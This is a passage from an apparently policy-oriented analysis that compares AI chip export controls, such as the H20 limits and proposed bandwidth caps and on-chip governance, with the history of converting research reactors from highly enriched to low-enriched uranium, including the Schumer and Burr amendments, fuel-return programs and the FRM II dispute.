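| Power | 0.7 kW | 2.7 kW |
| Memory | 80 GB | about 640 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | about 27 TB/s |
| Rental per hour | $5.28 | about $12.40 |

On paper, matching one H100's arithmetic with H20s costs 2.3 times as much to rent and uses nearly four times as much power. It takes 6.7 H20s, which would cost about $80,000 to buy at IFP's price of about $12,000 each. Together they have eight times the H100's memory bandwidth, which helps a trained model generate text.

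The actual penalty in training is higher because more chips have to exchange results. A thousand H100s fit in 125 servers of eight chips each, while matching them with H20s takes about 836 servers, with more cables and switches and more parts that can fail. Yan and colleagues found that five H20s could not replace one H800 in training. They had assumed that five would match one in theory, although the chips' specifications give 6.7. Their measured costs imply that about nine would be needed, which makes training 3.12 times as expensive.

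Space is a smaller obstacle. IFP estimated that 2,700 H20s, which together can do about as much arithmetic per second as 400 H100s, would fit in 85 racks occupying about 430 cubic metres, including aisles.

However, counting chips can exaggerate what a buyer gains. IFP described a Chinese order for 1.3 million H20s as more than six times the size of Colossus, then the largest AI cluster, which had 200,000 accelerators. In arithmetic throughput, the order equals about 200,000 H100s, or roughly one Colossus, which is still a very large amount of computing power.

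The limit on the H20 makes large-scale training two to three times as expensive, but still possible. The added cost might deter a university or a small company. Washington is most concerned about governments that consider AI strategically important and the large companies they support, and those buyers could afford it.

### Limits on connecting chips

Several proposals would restrict how many chips can work together, since training a large model takes far more of them than running it.

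Low bandwidth between chips can severely limit training performance. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) modelled training a trillion-weight AI system on 8,000 satellites. Limited bandwidth between the satellites cut performance to 0.1% to 1% of what a comparable data centre on the ground could achieve.

In 2024, researchers at the think tank RAND proposed a "Fixed Set", in which the manufacturer or a regulator would authorise a particular group of chips, called a pod, to exchange data at full speed. Each chip could communicate only slowly with chips outside its pod. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, discusses a version of this idea. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), that version came from a BIS request for public comment and would limit traffic with chips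 outside the pod to less than 1 GB/s.

Two pods training the 30-billion-weight model together may need to exchange an adjustment for every weight at each step, or about 60 GB. A 900 GB/s link can move that in less than a tenth of a second. A link capped at 1 GB/s would take a minute, and a training run has many thousands of steps. The same cap would hardly affect a chatbot, because answers to users are only a few bytes per token.

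*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using special networking equipment to add the restriction to existing data centres. A physical switch would allow either ordinary traffic, at around 400 gigabits per second, or very slow traffic, at around 1 megabit per second. Inspectors could check switches and cameras without seeing what the chips were doing. The paper suggests pods of around a hundred chips might be small enough to prevent large training runs. Even smaller pods could also prevent a company from serving the largest models.

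The choice of speed cap also matters for reinforcement learning. The chips that generate text need a new copy of the weights after each update, which is another 60 GB for this model. Gao and colleagues moved a 61 GB model between clusters in about 30 seconds over an ordinary network. A cap of 1 GB/s would double that time and probably leave much reinforcement learning practical. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take more than five days. A regulator would therefore have to decide whether it objects only to training a model from scratch or also to improving an existing one.

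A fixed pod limits what civil users can do. A hospital group could run a medical model on it and researchers could fine-tune a small model, but a company could not join its pods to train a large model for weather forecasting or drug discovery. Operators would also need new authorisation to regroup chips when their needs changed, and perhaps to replace a broken chip.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative, an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on their total bandwidth. A regulator could raise the cap for an approved civil project. This would reduce the burden on legitimate users, but the regulator would have to judge how they intend to use the chips, which BIS tried to avoid by controlling the chips themselves.

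Nobody sells a chip with such a limit yet. Ansari rates limits inside the chip as speculative and limits in outside networking equipment as possible in the near term. He found no quantitative study of which bandwidth would prevent the largest training runs while allowing legitimate scientific computing, so any limit set now would be a guess.

Any bandwidth cap may also become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but they suggest that a bandwidth limit would need to be revised repeatedly, like BIS's limits on arithmetic.

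Security is another unsolved problem. CNAS proposed a security module that would stop a chip from working unless it had current software and, where required, a valid operating licence. Leading chips already contain some of the necessary parts, but manufacturers did not design those parts to withstand a well-funded opponent who owns the hardware. CNAS estimated that firms could develop that protection in 18 months to four years. In the meantime, chips could show lasting evidence of tampering, but this would help only if someone could inspect them.

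Foreign buyers would also have reason to distrust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect governments to worry about hidden functions in a rival's design. They suggest joint development, or duplicate security processors made by rival blocs, which might raise the cost of the protection from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. They also suggest that independent inspectors oversee production. Governments would still need to manage the stock of older chips without the protection.

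CNAS argued that reliable on-chip controls could replace some broad export bans, which hurt American firms and encourage customers to buy elsewhere. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* similarly proposes tightening controls only on chips that lack certified security features, which could include sale in fixed sets. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, interest in such hardware has revived since the United States decided in January 2026 to license H200 exports.

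### What the H20 separates, compared with LEU fuel

A high-performance reactor that converts to LEU loses perhaps a tenth of its neutron flux, and its fresh fuel can no longer be used directly in a practical weapon. By contrast, the cuts Nvidia made to produce the H20 limit some types of calculation more than others, and civil and military users need both types.

The H20 is poor at some of the military and surveillance work that the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to limit, but also at civil work that needs the same kinds of arithmetic. A surveillance system that scans millions of messages and flags a few mostly reads text, which takes a lot of arithmetic, as does a civil system that searches medical records or legal contracts. Simulations of nuclear weapons usually need very precise 64-bit arithmetic, as do many climate and engineering simulations. Nvidia cut the H20's 64-bit performance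 even more sharply than its performance on the arithmetic used for AI.

The H20 remains good at running a finished model that writes long answers, whether for a student solving a mathematics problem or an officer drafting a plan. It can also help adapt an existing model. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) warned that it was now feasible to use American chips to fine-tune a version of R1 for the Chinese military. The committee was describing a possible product, but the measurements make its concern plausible because fine-tuning takes much less arithmetic than training a model from scratch.

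Cutting a chip's arithmetic speed works best against the training of new, very large models, which is also where Chinese civil developers lose most. They lose far more than the tenth that reactor scientists lost by converting to LEU. The security gain is also less complete than with LEU, because a buyer can make up the lost speed by using seven to nine H20s in place of each H100.

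## What brought reactor operators and governments to agree

Reactor operators gain very little from conversion. They have to prepare a new safety case, take it through licensing and often accept a somewhat lower neutron flux, while the lower risk of theft or diversion mostly benefits other people. The United States could not order foreign operators to convert, but it was the world's largest supplier of HEU and could pay for new fuel and take the old fuel away.

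### Conditions on supply

American exports of HEU fell from nearly 700 kg in 1978 to about 160 kg in 1990. Much of the restraint rested on government policy, which a later administration could have relaxed. In October 1992 Congress wrote it into law through the Schumer Amendment, named after Charles Schumer, then a congressman from New York. Under the U.S. Code's *42 USC 2160d*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may license an export of HEU for a research reactor only if it finds that:

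1. no LEU fuel or target exists that the reactor could use;
2. the recipient has promised to switch to LEU whenever it becomes usable there;
3. the US government is actively developing an LEU fuel or target for that reactor.

The first test denies HEU to operators who could already convert. Under the second, operators whose LEU fuel doesn't exist yet receive HEU now in exchange for a commitment to give it up later. The third applies to the US government, which loses the right to supply a reactor with HEU if it stops working on that reactor's replacement fuel. A foreign operator therefore has a reason to want the American fuel program to continue. On a strict reading, the government could not have met this test for the most demanding reactors when the law passed, because budget cuts had halted RERTR's fuel development at the end of 1989.

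The United States exported no HEU in 1995 or 1996 and made only a handful of shipments over the next decade. The amendment was only part of the reason, since exports had been falling for years. But it required operators to promise to convert before they could receive more HEU, and those who needed regular deliveries of fresh fuel couldn't put off that promise for long.

Operators also wanted their competitors to face the same terms. In 1995 Paul Leventhal and Alan Kuperman of the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington campaign group, told RERTR's annual meeting that operators had accepted the costs of conversion because the policy was universal. Every reactor that could convert had to do so, the others would follow once they had a suitable fuel, and nobody would build a new reactor that ran on HEU. Without that guarantee, an operator who converted might lose scientists or isotope customers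 to a rival who had not. Leventhal and Kuperman were advocates, but South Africa's conduct supports their claim. The operator of its SAFARI reactor reportedly would not cooperate until it knew that a similar Dutch reactor at Petten was converting.

The Schumer Amendment covers only American exports, so it puts less pressure on buyers who can get HEU elsewhere. Congress also relaxed it in 2005 for some producers of medical isotopes. Each export still needs a licence, which gives outside groups a chance to object. In 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, asked the regulator for a hearing on a planned export of 93.35% enriched uranium. Laura Holgate, an NTI vice president and former ambassador to the IAEA, supported the request in *Declaration of Laura S. H. Holgate* (2019).

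### Who paid

The terms on cost are clearest in the United States, where the regulator wrote them down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Limiting the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium* (1986) applied to the research reactors the commission licensed, most of them at universities. It barred new reactors from using HEU unless they had a "unique purpose". Operators of existing reactors could not order more HEU once an acceptable LEU fuel was available, and had to replace all the HEU they held.

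The requirement to convert depended on federal funding. By March 1987, each operator had to submit a conversion plan, with a certificate from the Department of Energy or another agency that funding was available. An operator who couldn't get the certificate only had to say so and resubmit the plan every twelve months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set no deadline for conversion itself.

The Commission defined the costs generously. The government could pay for new fuel, the transport of old and new fuel, safety analyses, revenue lost while the reactor was shut, and the more frequent refueling that LEU might require. Commercial operators could also claim the remaining value of their HEU. The Commission put the measurable cost for all affected operators at $12 million to $16 million, or about half a million dollars for each of the 28 facilities it counted that the rule might affect.

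Several universities worried more about legal challenges than about the fuel. Converting a reactor changes its licence, and opponents of the reactor could use the change to demand a hearing. Some operators pointed to the recent closure of the reactor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and said they could not afford to fight determined opponents. The Commission therefore decided to order each conversion itself and have its own staff defend the order at any hearing, which the university would not have to attend. This cost the government little and removed an objection that paying for the fuel would not have resolved.

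An operator could also ask for an exemption under the "unique purpose" clause, which covered experiments of national importance, reactor development based on HEU, research that needed a neutron flux attainable only with HEU, and specially designed cores that could not work without it. An exempt operator still had to use fuel as close to 20% enrichment as was available and acceptable to the Commission. American regulators had thus adopted the principle behind interim fuel thirty years before the National Academies proposed it.

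One commissioner, James Asselstine, objected to extending the funding condition to commercial reactors. Universities had long depended on federal support, but the Commission had never discussed whether companies would suffer severe hardship if they had to pay. He called the condition a loophole that might let commercial reactors avoid converting. The Commission's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, thought that no operator should have to convert if the government paid for no conversions, but that companies should convert at their own expense if it paid only for universities.

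Asselstine's objection had some merit. In 2016 General Electric's test reactor in California still ran on HEU, although it could have used an existing LEU fuel. The National Academies found that, until shortly before then, a legal dispute between the company and the Department of Energy had kept the program from paying the operators even to discuss conversion. The rule also took effect slowly at universities. In 2008 five university reactors still used HEU, although three of them didn't need a new kind of fuel to convert.

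The Commission hoped that American conversions would persuade foreign operators to convert too. The State Department told it that the effect on negotiations might be marginal, and that converting reactors built to run for life on their first load of fuel had no significant nonproliferation benefit. Those made up 16 of the 28 reactors. The Commission went ahead partly because it also wanted to reduce the risk of theft in the United States. The American example was incomplete, because the rule did not cover the Department of Energy's own reactors and the department was planning a large new one that would run on HEU. The department dropped that project in 1995, mainly because of the cost.

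The United States could not amend the licences of foreign reactors, so it offered to pay for things their operators wanted, such as full loads of LEU fuel and reactor improvements. Some of these offers were arranged through the Nuclear Security Summits, which brought heads of government together between 2010 and 2016. The United States also supported European work on denser fuel, with about $4 million a year in the mid-2010s, although part of that money went to American researchers.

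Funding for RERTR was unreliable for the program's first twenty years. The energy secretary initially requested nothing for fiscal 1982, and the department requested only $300,000 for fiscal 1991, when the program sought $15 million over five years to finish developing its advanced fuels. Supporters in Congress and elsewhere in government kept it going. Funding improved after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when officials began to worry that terrorists would steal fuel from research reactors. In 2004 the Department of Energy combined conversion and fuel removal in the Global Threat Reduction Initiative and pledged about $450 million over ten years. Reactor operators therefore had much less reason to trust an American promise of future fuel in 1990 than in 2005.

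### The return of spent fuel

An operator who can't dispose of spent fuel has to store and guard it. Many countries with a research reactor have no nuclear power stations, and so no other reason to build a permanent store. Returning the fuel to its supplier was therefore very useful to them, and it also removed HEU from the site.

The United States had offered to take back spent fuel since 1968, before it had any conversion program. The offer made American reactors more attractive to buyers, and the government reportedly also wanted the leftover HEU for its weapons. But the policy lapsed for HEU in 1988 and for LEU in 1992, because the Department of Energy had not completed the environmental study required for renewal. For several years, operators had no assurance that anyone would take the HEU left over from a conversion or the spent LEU their reactors would produce afterward.

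In 1996 the department started a new return program that accepted both HEU and LEU fuel supplied by the United States. If the program had accepted only HEU, operators would have lost a disposal route by converting, giving them a reason to keep using HEU. Most countries paid a fee that depended on their income. The offer also had an end date, so operators who delayed too long risked having to keep the fuel. The department extended that date from 2006 to May 2019, which helped operators who converted late but presumably reduced the pressure to meet the next deadline.

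By March 2008 the United States had received 8,078 spent fuel assemblies in 41 shipments. Of the 34 countries that had received American HEU, 28 had taken part and 12 had returned everything. Transport, final storage and legal agreements with the states that host federal nuclear sites limited the pace. The agreements restrict how much spent fuel the government can bring in.

Soviet-supplied fuel had to go elsewhere. In 1994 the United States shipped 581 kg of HEU out of a factory in Kazakhstan. Four years later, after talks with Russia stalled, it arranged for Britain to take about 5 kg from a closed reactor in Georgia. Both shipments led to public protests, and the American and British governments concluded that they couldn't import any more, which left Russia as the remaining destination.

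The United States, Russia and the IAEA agreed on a separate return program, which began in 1999. At first, Russia took only fresh fuel, because spent fuel needed environmental licences that were hard to obtain. The first spent fuel, containing 63 kg of HEU, arrived from Uzbekistan in 2006. The next year, the Czech Republic returned spent fuel containing 80 kg of HEU, and the United States provided $35 million for the transport, or almost $440,000 per kilogram of HEU.

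For years, none of the American offices had a clear mandate or enough money to remove the HEU from a reactor at Vinča in Serbia. NTI contributed its own money, and in 2002 the fresh fuel was sent to Russia under IAEA auspices. Holgate said this was enough for more than two bombs and credited the project with showing that several partners could share the work of removing HEU. The Department of Energy later used the same arrangement elsewhere.

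### Soviet-supplied reactors, in two steps

For the reactors it had supplied abroad, the Soviet Union planned to go to 36% fuel first and below 20% later. Iraq's reactor, for example, had used 80% fuel. To keep the same amount of uranium-235 in the core, the two steps would need these increases in the amount of uranium:

from 80% to 36%: 80 / 36 = 2.2 times

from 36% to 19.75%: 36 / 19.75 = 1.8 times

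from 80% to 19.75% directly: 80 / 19.75 = 4.1 times

Each step required much less work from the fuel developers than making the whole change at once, and the customer got a less dangerous fuel in the meantime.

The second step did not come until the 1990s, when Russia, now working with American institutes, started its own program to produce 20% fuel. According to the National Academies, by 2016 every Soviet-supplied reactor outside the former Soviet Union had converted, and nearly all the HEU had gone back to Russia. Among the former Soviet republics other than Russia, only Belarus and Kazakhstan still had reactors to convert.

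Russia was much more willing to cooperate on foreign reactors than to convert its own. It already had nuclear weapons, so it did not see HEU at home as a proliferation risk, but it did see HEU in countries without weapons as one. It also had a commercial reason to cooperate abroad, because it could sell the replacement fuel. In December 2014, months after it had in effect ended most of its nuclear security cooperation with the United States, Russia still took back 37 kg of HEU from Kazakhstan.

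### Terms fitted to the country

Many of the remaining obstacles concerned national pride, legal form or trust in the supplier. The National Academies described several conversions in which the low-enriched uranium fuel was ready but the host government wanted something else first.

Chile would convert only if it could make the silicide fuel itself. Its partners helped it build a fabrication plant, train the staff and qualify the fuel, and the conversion took ten years. Buying the fuel from an established manufacturer would surely have been quicker, but Chile no longer had to rely on a foreign factory. Agreeing to Chile's condition carried little risk, because a plant that presses LEU into plates cannot enrich it.

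Mexico was willing to convert and to return its spent fuel, but preferred an international arrangement to a bilateral deal with the United States. The IAEA therefore handled the policy agreements, inspected the fuel in France and Mexico, and acted as the intermediary when fuel passed between the two governments. This changed whom Mexico had agreed with but left the physical work much the same as under a bilateral deal, and the United States gave up nothing of substance.

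In Libya the difficulty was technical, because its reactor was to receive a Russian LEU fuel that no reactor had used. A foreign fuel expert and a Libyan colleague checked quality control at the Russian factory. Other specialists installed an underwater inspection system at the reactor and equipment to detect a leaking fuel element from traces in the cooling water, and trained the local staff to use both. The Libyans could then look for faults themselves instead of relying on the supplier's assurances.

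The Chinese-built reactors involved more governments. China had installed Miniature Neutron Source Reactors at home and in five other countries, among them Ghana and Nigeria. Universities and institutes use these tiny reactors, which produce about 30 kilowatts, for teaching and analysing samples. Each holds about 1 kg of uranium enriched to more than 90%. Neither China nor its customers had taken part in earlier efforts to reduce HEU use.

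In 2005 the American program set up a project through the IAEA to find out whether these reactors could convert, and every country that operated one joined. Engineers found that they could run on fuel enriched to about 12.5%, well below the LEU limit. They also wrote a general safety analysis that each country could adapt, so small institutes didn't have to start from scratch. With American cooperation, the China Institute of Atomic Energy built a facility where its staff could measure and adjust each new core before shipping it. The old cores were to return to China. Ghana converted its reactor in 2017 and Nigeria followed in 2018.

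China's part was probably decisive, since it had designed the reactors, could make the new cores and could take back the old ones. The arrangement also gave China paid or at least prestigious work as a supplier. Converting any one of these reactors improves security only modestly, because a thief would have to rob about a dozen of them to collect a critical mass, even with a thick reflector. Holgate nonetheless argues that even small quantities of HEU are worth worrying about. A country that has no HEU also no longer needs to guard any.

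### The totals and how officials count them

The program converted its 111th reactor in December 2025. This was Kyoto University's critical assembly, which runs at almost no power and lets researchers test how a core behaves. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) describes a decade of work by several countries. Kyoto had switched one of its three cores to silicide fuel in 2024. The other two needed a new uranium-molybdenum fuel. South Korea's atomic energy institute made the powder for it, and Framatome made the finished pieces.

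The conversion is a diplomatic and manufacturing achievement, but it provides little evidence about whether molybdenum fuel will survive in a high-power reactor, because a critical assembly hardly irradiates its fuel. When NNSA announced the conversion, the facility had not operated since 2021 and was still waiting for Japan's regulator to approve its restart.

The total of 111 includes shutdowns, very few of which resulted from HEU policy. Shutdowns made up 23 of the 50 reactors that the program added to its count from 2004 to 2014. RERTR had counted only conversions before 2004, so part of the apparent acceleration that year came from the change in counting. The National Academies tabulated 17 shutdowns for 2009 to 2014. Seven were in Russia, and two of those were on an icebreaker, the *Rossiya*, and had never been research reactors.

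A reactor counts as converted once it has a single LEU assembly, so the total can also include sites that still hold HEU, as Michigan's did until 1987. A 1 kg Chinese-built core also counts the same as a critical assembly, which can have hundreds of kilograms of barely used HEU on site. The committee wanted the program to call a conversion complete only once all the HEU had been removed, and to publish the yearly reduction in weapon-grade fuel shipped to reactors.

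Even by the official count, progress has slowed. The total was 90 in early 2015 and has risen by 21 in almost eleven years, or about two a year, compared with more than four a year over the previous decade. If the list still contains the 200 reactors it had in 2014, the program would need to convert or close about nine a year to finish by 2035.

The number of kilograms removed is a better measure of the danger because it counts material that has left. The National Academies reported these amounts at the end of 2014. The last row covers what officials call "gap" material, which is HEU and plutonium that neither fuel-return program would accept.

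| Program | Removed by end of 2014 | Still planned | Target year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-supplied HEU | 1,264 kg | 447 kg | 2019 |
| Russian-supplied HEU | 2,121 kg | 404 kg | 2020 |
| Gap material | 1,825 kg | 1,431 kg | 2022 |
| Total | 5,210 kg | 2,282 kg | |

NNSA (2026) put the total since 1996 at more than 7,350 kg of HEU and plutonium. This figure, reported about four years after the last target date in the 2014 plans, is close to the 7,492 kg total in those plans. The two may not be exactly comparable, because the newer figure includes material that NNSA did not remove but confirmed had been disposed of.

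These plans never covered everything the United States had exported. The American-supplied HEU in the table, whether removed or planned for removal, totals about 1.7 tonnes, compared with 25.6 tonnes exported. Reactors had consumed some of the rest, and some had gone back to the United States before 1996. The return program also excluded experimental fuels and HEU in forms other than reactor fuel. In 2007 the Department of Energy classed more than 12 tonnes of material in Belgium, Britain, Canada and France as secure or already on an acceptable path to disposal, and left it out of its plans.

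Holgate told a conference in Oslo that by 2018 the number of countries holding HEU had fallen from 50 to 22 in a couple of decades, and that South America had none left. The claim about South America was wrong. Venezuela had closed its RV-1 reactor in 1991, and the United States removed 56 American-supplied fuel assemblies in 1998 and 1999. But the reactor also had British fuel, which stayed until 2026, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026). The removal program was organised by country of origin, so it took the American fuel and left the British fuel behind.

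The final shipment held 13.5 kg of uranium enriched to just above 20%. That is only about a tenth of a critical mass with a thick reflector, whereas the same weight at 93% enrichment would exceed one. The removal left Venezuela with no HEU, but it reduced the danger far less than the weight alone suggests. The Department of Energy plans to process the uranium into HALEU for new reactors.

The American and Venezuelan governments disagree about why the removal happened when it did. NNSA credited President Trump's leadership and said that the teams had done in months what would normally take years. American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and the energy secretary visited Caracas in February to prepare the removal. *US removes 13.5 kilos of highly enriched uranium from Venezuela's RV-1 reactor* (MercoPress, 2026) reports that Venezuela's transitional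 government said it had been requesting the operation for a long time, and that it became urgent after an American strike on 3 January landed about 50 metres from the old reactor. If Venezuela's account is right, the fuel could have left much earlier with its consent, and the countries able to take the fuel were responsible for the delay.

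## Where conversion stalled or was refused

Most operators agreed to convert because they were offered free fuel and a place to send their old HEU, but some refused. The designers of a new reactor in Munich would not accept a weaker or more expensive machine. Russia thought HEU on its own territory was safe. Companies that make medical isotopes persuaded Congress to relax the American export condition. Iran converted its reactor but then could not agree with foreign suppliers on the next load of fuel.

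### Munich's new reactor

The Technical University of Munich decided around 1985 to design FRM II for HEU, just as the silicide fuel that made most conversions possible was nearing approval. The reactor's designers wanted a very small core so that many neutrons would escape into the surrounding tank of heavy water, where tubes carry them to the instruments. FRM II reaches a peak flux of 8 × 10¹⁴ neutrons per square centimeter per second at only 20 megawatts, with a single fuel element that contains 8.1 kg of uranium enriched to 93%.

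In the university's own studies from the 1980s, the HEU core had a peak flux 35% higher than an LEU version, according to the trade journal NEI Magazine. Choosing LEU would therefore have reduced the peak flux by about 26% (1 − 1/1.35 ≈ 0.26).

Argonne's conversion engineers proposed LEU designs in 1995, before construction began. *An Alternative LEU Design for the FRM-II* (Hanan, Mo and colleagues, 1996) described a core with the same 7.5 kg of uranium-235 as the HEU design in 2.4 times the volume. With the power raised to 32 megawatts, the calculated peak flux and 50-day cycle matched those of the HEU design. NEI Magazine reported that an LEU version would lose about 37% of the flux at 20 megawatts. The two results are consistent, since 20 megawatts is 62.5% of 32. The dispute was largely about whether Munich should build a more powerful reactor to avoid HEU.

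The university also objected on safety grounds, arguing that the wider fuel plates might become unstable in the fast cooling water, that the core would heat nearby equipment too much, and that an accident could release more radioactive material. Hanan and colleagues at Argonne replied that the plates would become unstable only if the water reached about 68 metres per second, almost four times the planned speed. Oak Ridge's HFIR had run with plates nearly as wide since 1965. They conceded that gamma radiation would heat the surrounding tank about 17% more, but said this was still well below the heating at a similar French reactor. They added that nobody had yet tested the HEU fuel Munich had chosen, whereas fourteen reactors were already running on LEU silicide. Argonne was promoting conversion and so was not neutral, but its answers were specific and relied partly on reactors already in operation.

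Construction started in 1996 with the HEU design. Two years later a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens won the federal election, and in January 1999 the research ministry appointed a commission to see whether conversion was still possible. The commission soon rejected the 32-megawatt design because it would have required rebuilding most of the plant. It found that converting before start-up was feasible and best for nonproliferation. But it did not clearly favour any one design, partly because Munich and Argonne had given it conflicting data.

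Glaser (2002), in *The Conversion of Research Reactors to Low-Enriched Fuel*, used independent simulations to try to settle the conflict. The table compares some of his results with Argonne's design. The cold source is a container of very cold liquid that slows neutrons for many of the experiments.

| Design | Power | Peak flux | Flux at the cold source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU core | 20 MW | 100% | 100% |
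| Argonne's LEU core of 1996 | 32 MW | 100% | about 100% |
| Larger core, silicide fuel at 26% | 20 MW | 79% | 87% |
| Larger core, molybdenum fuel at 19.75% | 20 MW | 78% | 85% |
| Original core size, molybdenum fuel at 50% | 20 MW | 95% | 96% |

Glaser considered the flux at the cold source more relevant than the peak flux, because the peak occurs close to the core, where no instrument collects neutrons. By that measure, an experiment would take about 18% longer in the larger molybdenum core. He preferred to start with fuel enriched to 26%, just above the LEU limit but made with a silicide that regulators had already approved, and to switch to LEU once the molybdenum fuel was ready.

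In October 2001 the federal and Bavarian governments agreed that FRM II would start on HEU and move to fuel of at most 50% enrichment by the end of 2010, the option that changed the reactor least. Glaser wrote that 50% fuel had basically no nonproliferation advantage. That seems too harsh given his own later risk scores for 45% fuel.

### Russian fuel and a conditional deadline

The United States would not supply HEU for the new FRM II reactor, but the refusal had little effect because Russia agreed to supply it in 1997. NEI Magazine described the contract as running for forty years. At the planned five fuel elements a year, FRM II would use about 40 kg of 93% enriched uranium annually, enough for more than three critical masses with a thick reflector.

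Operators who had already converted resented the exception. FRG-1, a 5-megawatt German reactor, switched to LEU in 1991 and lost roughly 15% of its flux. The reactor cost about $14 million a year to run, so NEI Magazine put the loss at $2.1 million a year. A 1980 international study had said conversion should cause only a "marginal" loss of performance, but did not define the term. The magazine reported that estimates of an acceptable loss ranged from 0–5% for FRM II to 20% or more for Argonne.

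Physics Today's *Neutron Source Revs Up with Bomb-Grade Fuel* (2003) reported that FRM II stood finished but idle for about two years before the federal government let it start. Its 2003 operating licence required conversion by the end of 2010, but only if a suitable fuel was available. The molybdenum fuel that everyone was counting on failed its tests in 2004, and the university missed the deadline. A second agreement moved the deadline to the end of 2018, which the university also missed. In 2020 the two governments agreed on a third timetable, under which the university would choose a fuel in 2023 and start the licensing procedure by 2025.

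The environmental group Bund Naturschutz sued to stop FRM II from using HEU. In June 2024 the Bavarian Administrative Court ruled against it, because nobody had yet developed and qualified a suitable fuel or made it available on an industrial scale. The Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal, and in August 2025 MLZ, the research centre that operates the reactor's instruments, announced that the dispute was over (*Confirmed in last instance*, 2025). FRM II may therefore keep using HEU until the new fuel is ready. The licence condition sets no legal deadline for the university to finish the fuel, although the failed tests show that much of the delay had technical causes.

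Sources disagree on whether the university met the 2025 deadline. FRM II's *The way to conversion* states that it submitted the application as planned. taz's *Forschungsreaktor in Bayern*, citing the Bavarian government's answer to a Green legislator, reports that the university sent only a brief letter without the technical documents the 2020 agreement required. The newspaper calls this a delaying tactic and adds that the Bavarian government would not give a timetable. Both accounts could be true. A complete application would have been difficult in 2025 because important fuel tests are still to come.

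In November 2026 Framatome completed the first two plates of the new fuel at their final size, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026). They contain depleted uranium, so they test the manufacturing process and will not go into the reactor. Framatome will next make LEU plates for an irradiation test in 2028. According to Abendzeitung's *Sechs Jahre Stillstand am Forschungsreaktor Garching*, usable fuel is expected in the early 2030s, more than twenty years after the original deadline.

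FRM II currently uses no HEU because it is not running. The university shut it down in 2020 during the pandemic, and it has since been waiting for a replacement central channel, the part that holds the fuel element. The university ordered the part in 2013 for delivery in autumn 2014. In early 2026 the operators still could not say when the reactor would restart. Scientists lose as many neutrons in a six-year shutdown as they would in sixty years at a 10% lower flux, and 10% is the largest reduction the university now expects from conversion.

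### Russia's reactors at home

When the National Academies reported in 2016, Russia had 32 civilian research reactors running on HEU, more than 40% of the world's total. It had helped convert the reactors it supplied abroad but had converted only one of its own.

The Soviet government saw no proliferation risk at home and rejected converting its own reactors early on. Its successors preferred to leave the highly enriched fuel at the reactors and guard it. They trusted their security measures, and Rosatom, the state nuclear company, was spending its research money on products it could sell. LEU fuel would probably have cost more, and many reactor operators and scientists opposed the change, as they had elsewhere.

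Loss of performance was a minor reason that reactors did not convert. From 2012 Russian and American engineers studied six reactors, which led to the conversion of Argus, a reactor at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute. The National Academies concluded that most of the others in Russia could also convert without losing performance if the government paid for it. Only six reactors and test assemblies could not switch to an existing or forthcoming LEU fuel under current plans. One of them, SM-3, would lose performance. Two more could technically run on LEU, but they burn partly used fuel from SM-3, so they depend on its HEU. Rosatom also wanted those two to produce more molybdenum-99, mostly for export.

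Russia's argument is reasonable about diversion, because a government with thousands of warheads doesn't need uranium from a research reactor, but it doesn't address theft. About half of the 32 facilities were critical or subcritical assemblies, whose large stocks of barely used fuel are not radioactive enough to deter a thief. These assemblies are also the easiest to do without, because computer simulations can now replace some of their work. Almost all of the decline in the number of Russia's HEU reactors has come from shutdowns.

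American officials had tried for years to change Russian policy. In the 1990s, participants in the annual RERTR meetings sent two letters to the Russian atomic energy ministry and received no reply. NEI Magazine also reported that Russia had not tested silicide fuel, although the United States had offered the know-how for free. At their 2005 Bratislava summit, Presidents Bush and Putin agreed to work on reactors in other countries, but Russia would not promise to convert its own. Several Russian operators later told the Americans that they were interested, but they reportedly had to wait for approval from the presidential administration.

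Nuclear security cooperation broke down in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. Rosatom stopped accepting American money for work outside its own priorities, the US Department of Energy suspended contact between its laboratories and Russian scientists, and Congress stopped funding conversions in Russia. The break ended the arrangement that had produced the feasibility studies and the conversion of Argus, though it did not cause Russia's reluctance to convert.

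The National Academies concluded that the United States and other governments had little influence left over these reactors. The Academies did suggest that foreign customers could create a commercial incentive by insisting on isotopes made without HEU, because Rosatom wanted to sell isotopes abroad.

### Medical isotopes and the Burr Amendment

Isotope producers can use HEU even when the reactor runs on LEU. They place small uranium targets beside the core for several days, then dissolve them and extract the molybdenum-99. Irradiation consumes only a few percent of the uranium-235, so the uranium left in the waste from an HEU target is still weapon-grade.

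An LEU target, like LEU fuel, needs almost five times as much uranium as the HEU version. The producer has to change the target or the chemical process, handle more uranium waste, and show drug regulators that the product is still pure. In the early 2000s, four producers in Canada, the Netherlands, Belgium and South Africa dominated the world market, and all four resisted conversion because of the cost and the risk of interrupting production.

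In 2003 the Canadian company MDS Nordion reportedly began lobbying against the Schumer Amendment's condition that producers promise to convert in return for American HEU. An attempt to change the law failed that year, but in 2005 Congress passed the Burr Amendment, which let producers in Canada, Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands receive American HEU for isotope production without making that promise.

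Supporters said the change protected patients. Molybdenum-99 loses half its radioactivity every 66 hours, so hospitals cannot stockpile it, and even a short break in production leads to cancelled scans. Opponents answered that the old law had never threatened the supply, because a producer did not have to convert until a usable LEU target existed. They thought American hospitals' heavy reliance on one old Canadian reactor was the greater danger. That reactor, at Chalk River in Ontario, began leaking in May 2009 and stayed shut for more than a year, which contributed to a worldwide shortage that easier access to HEU had not prevented.

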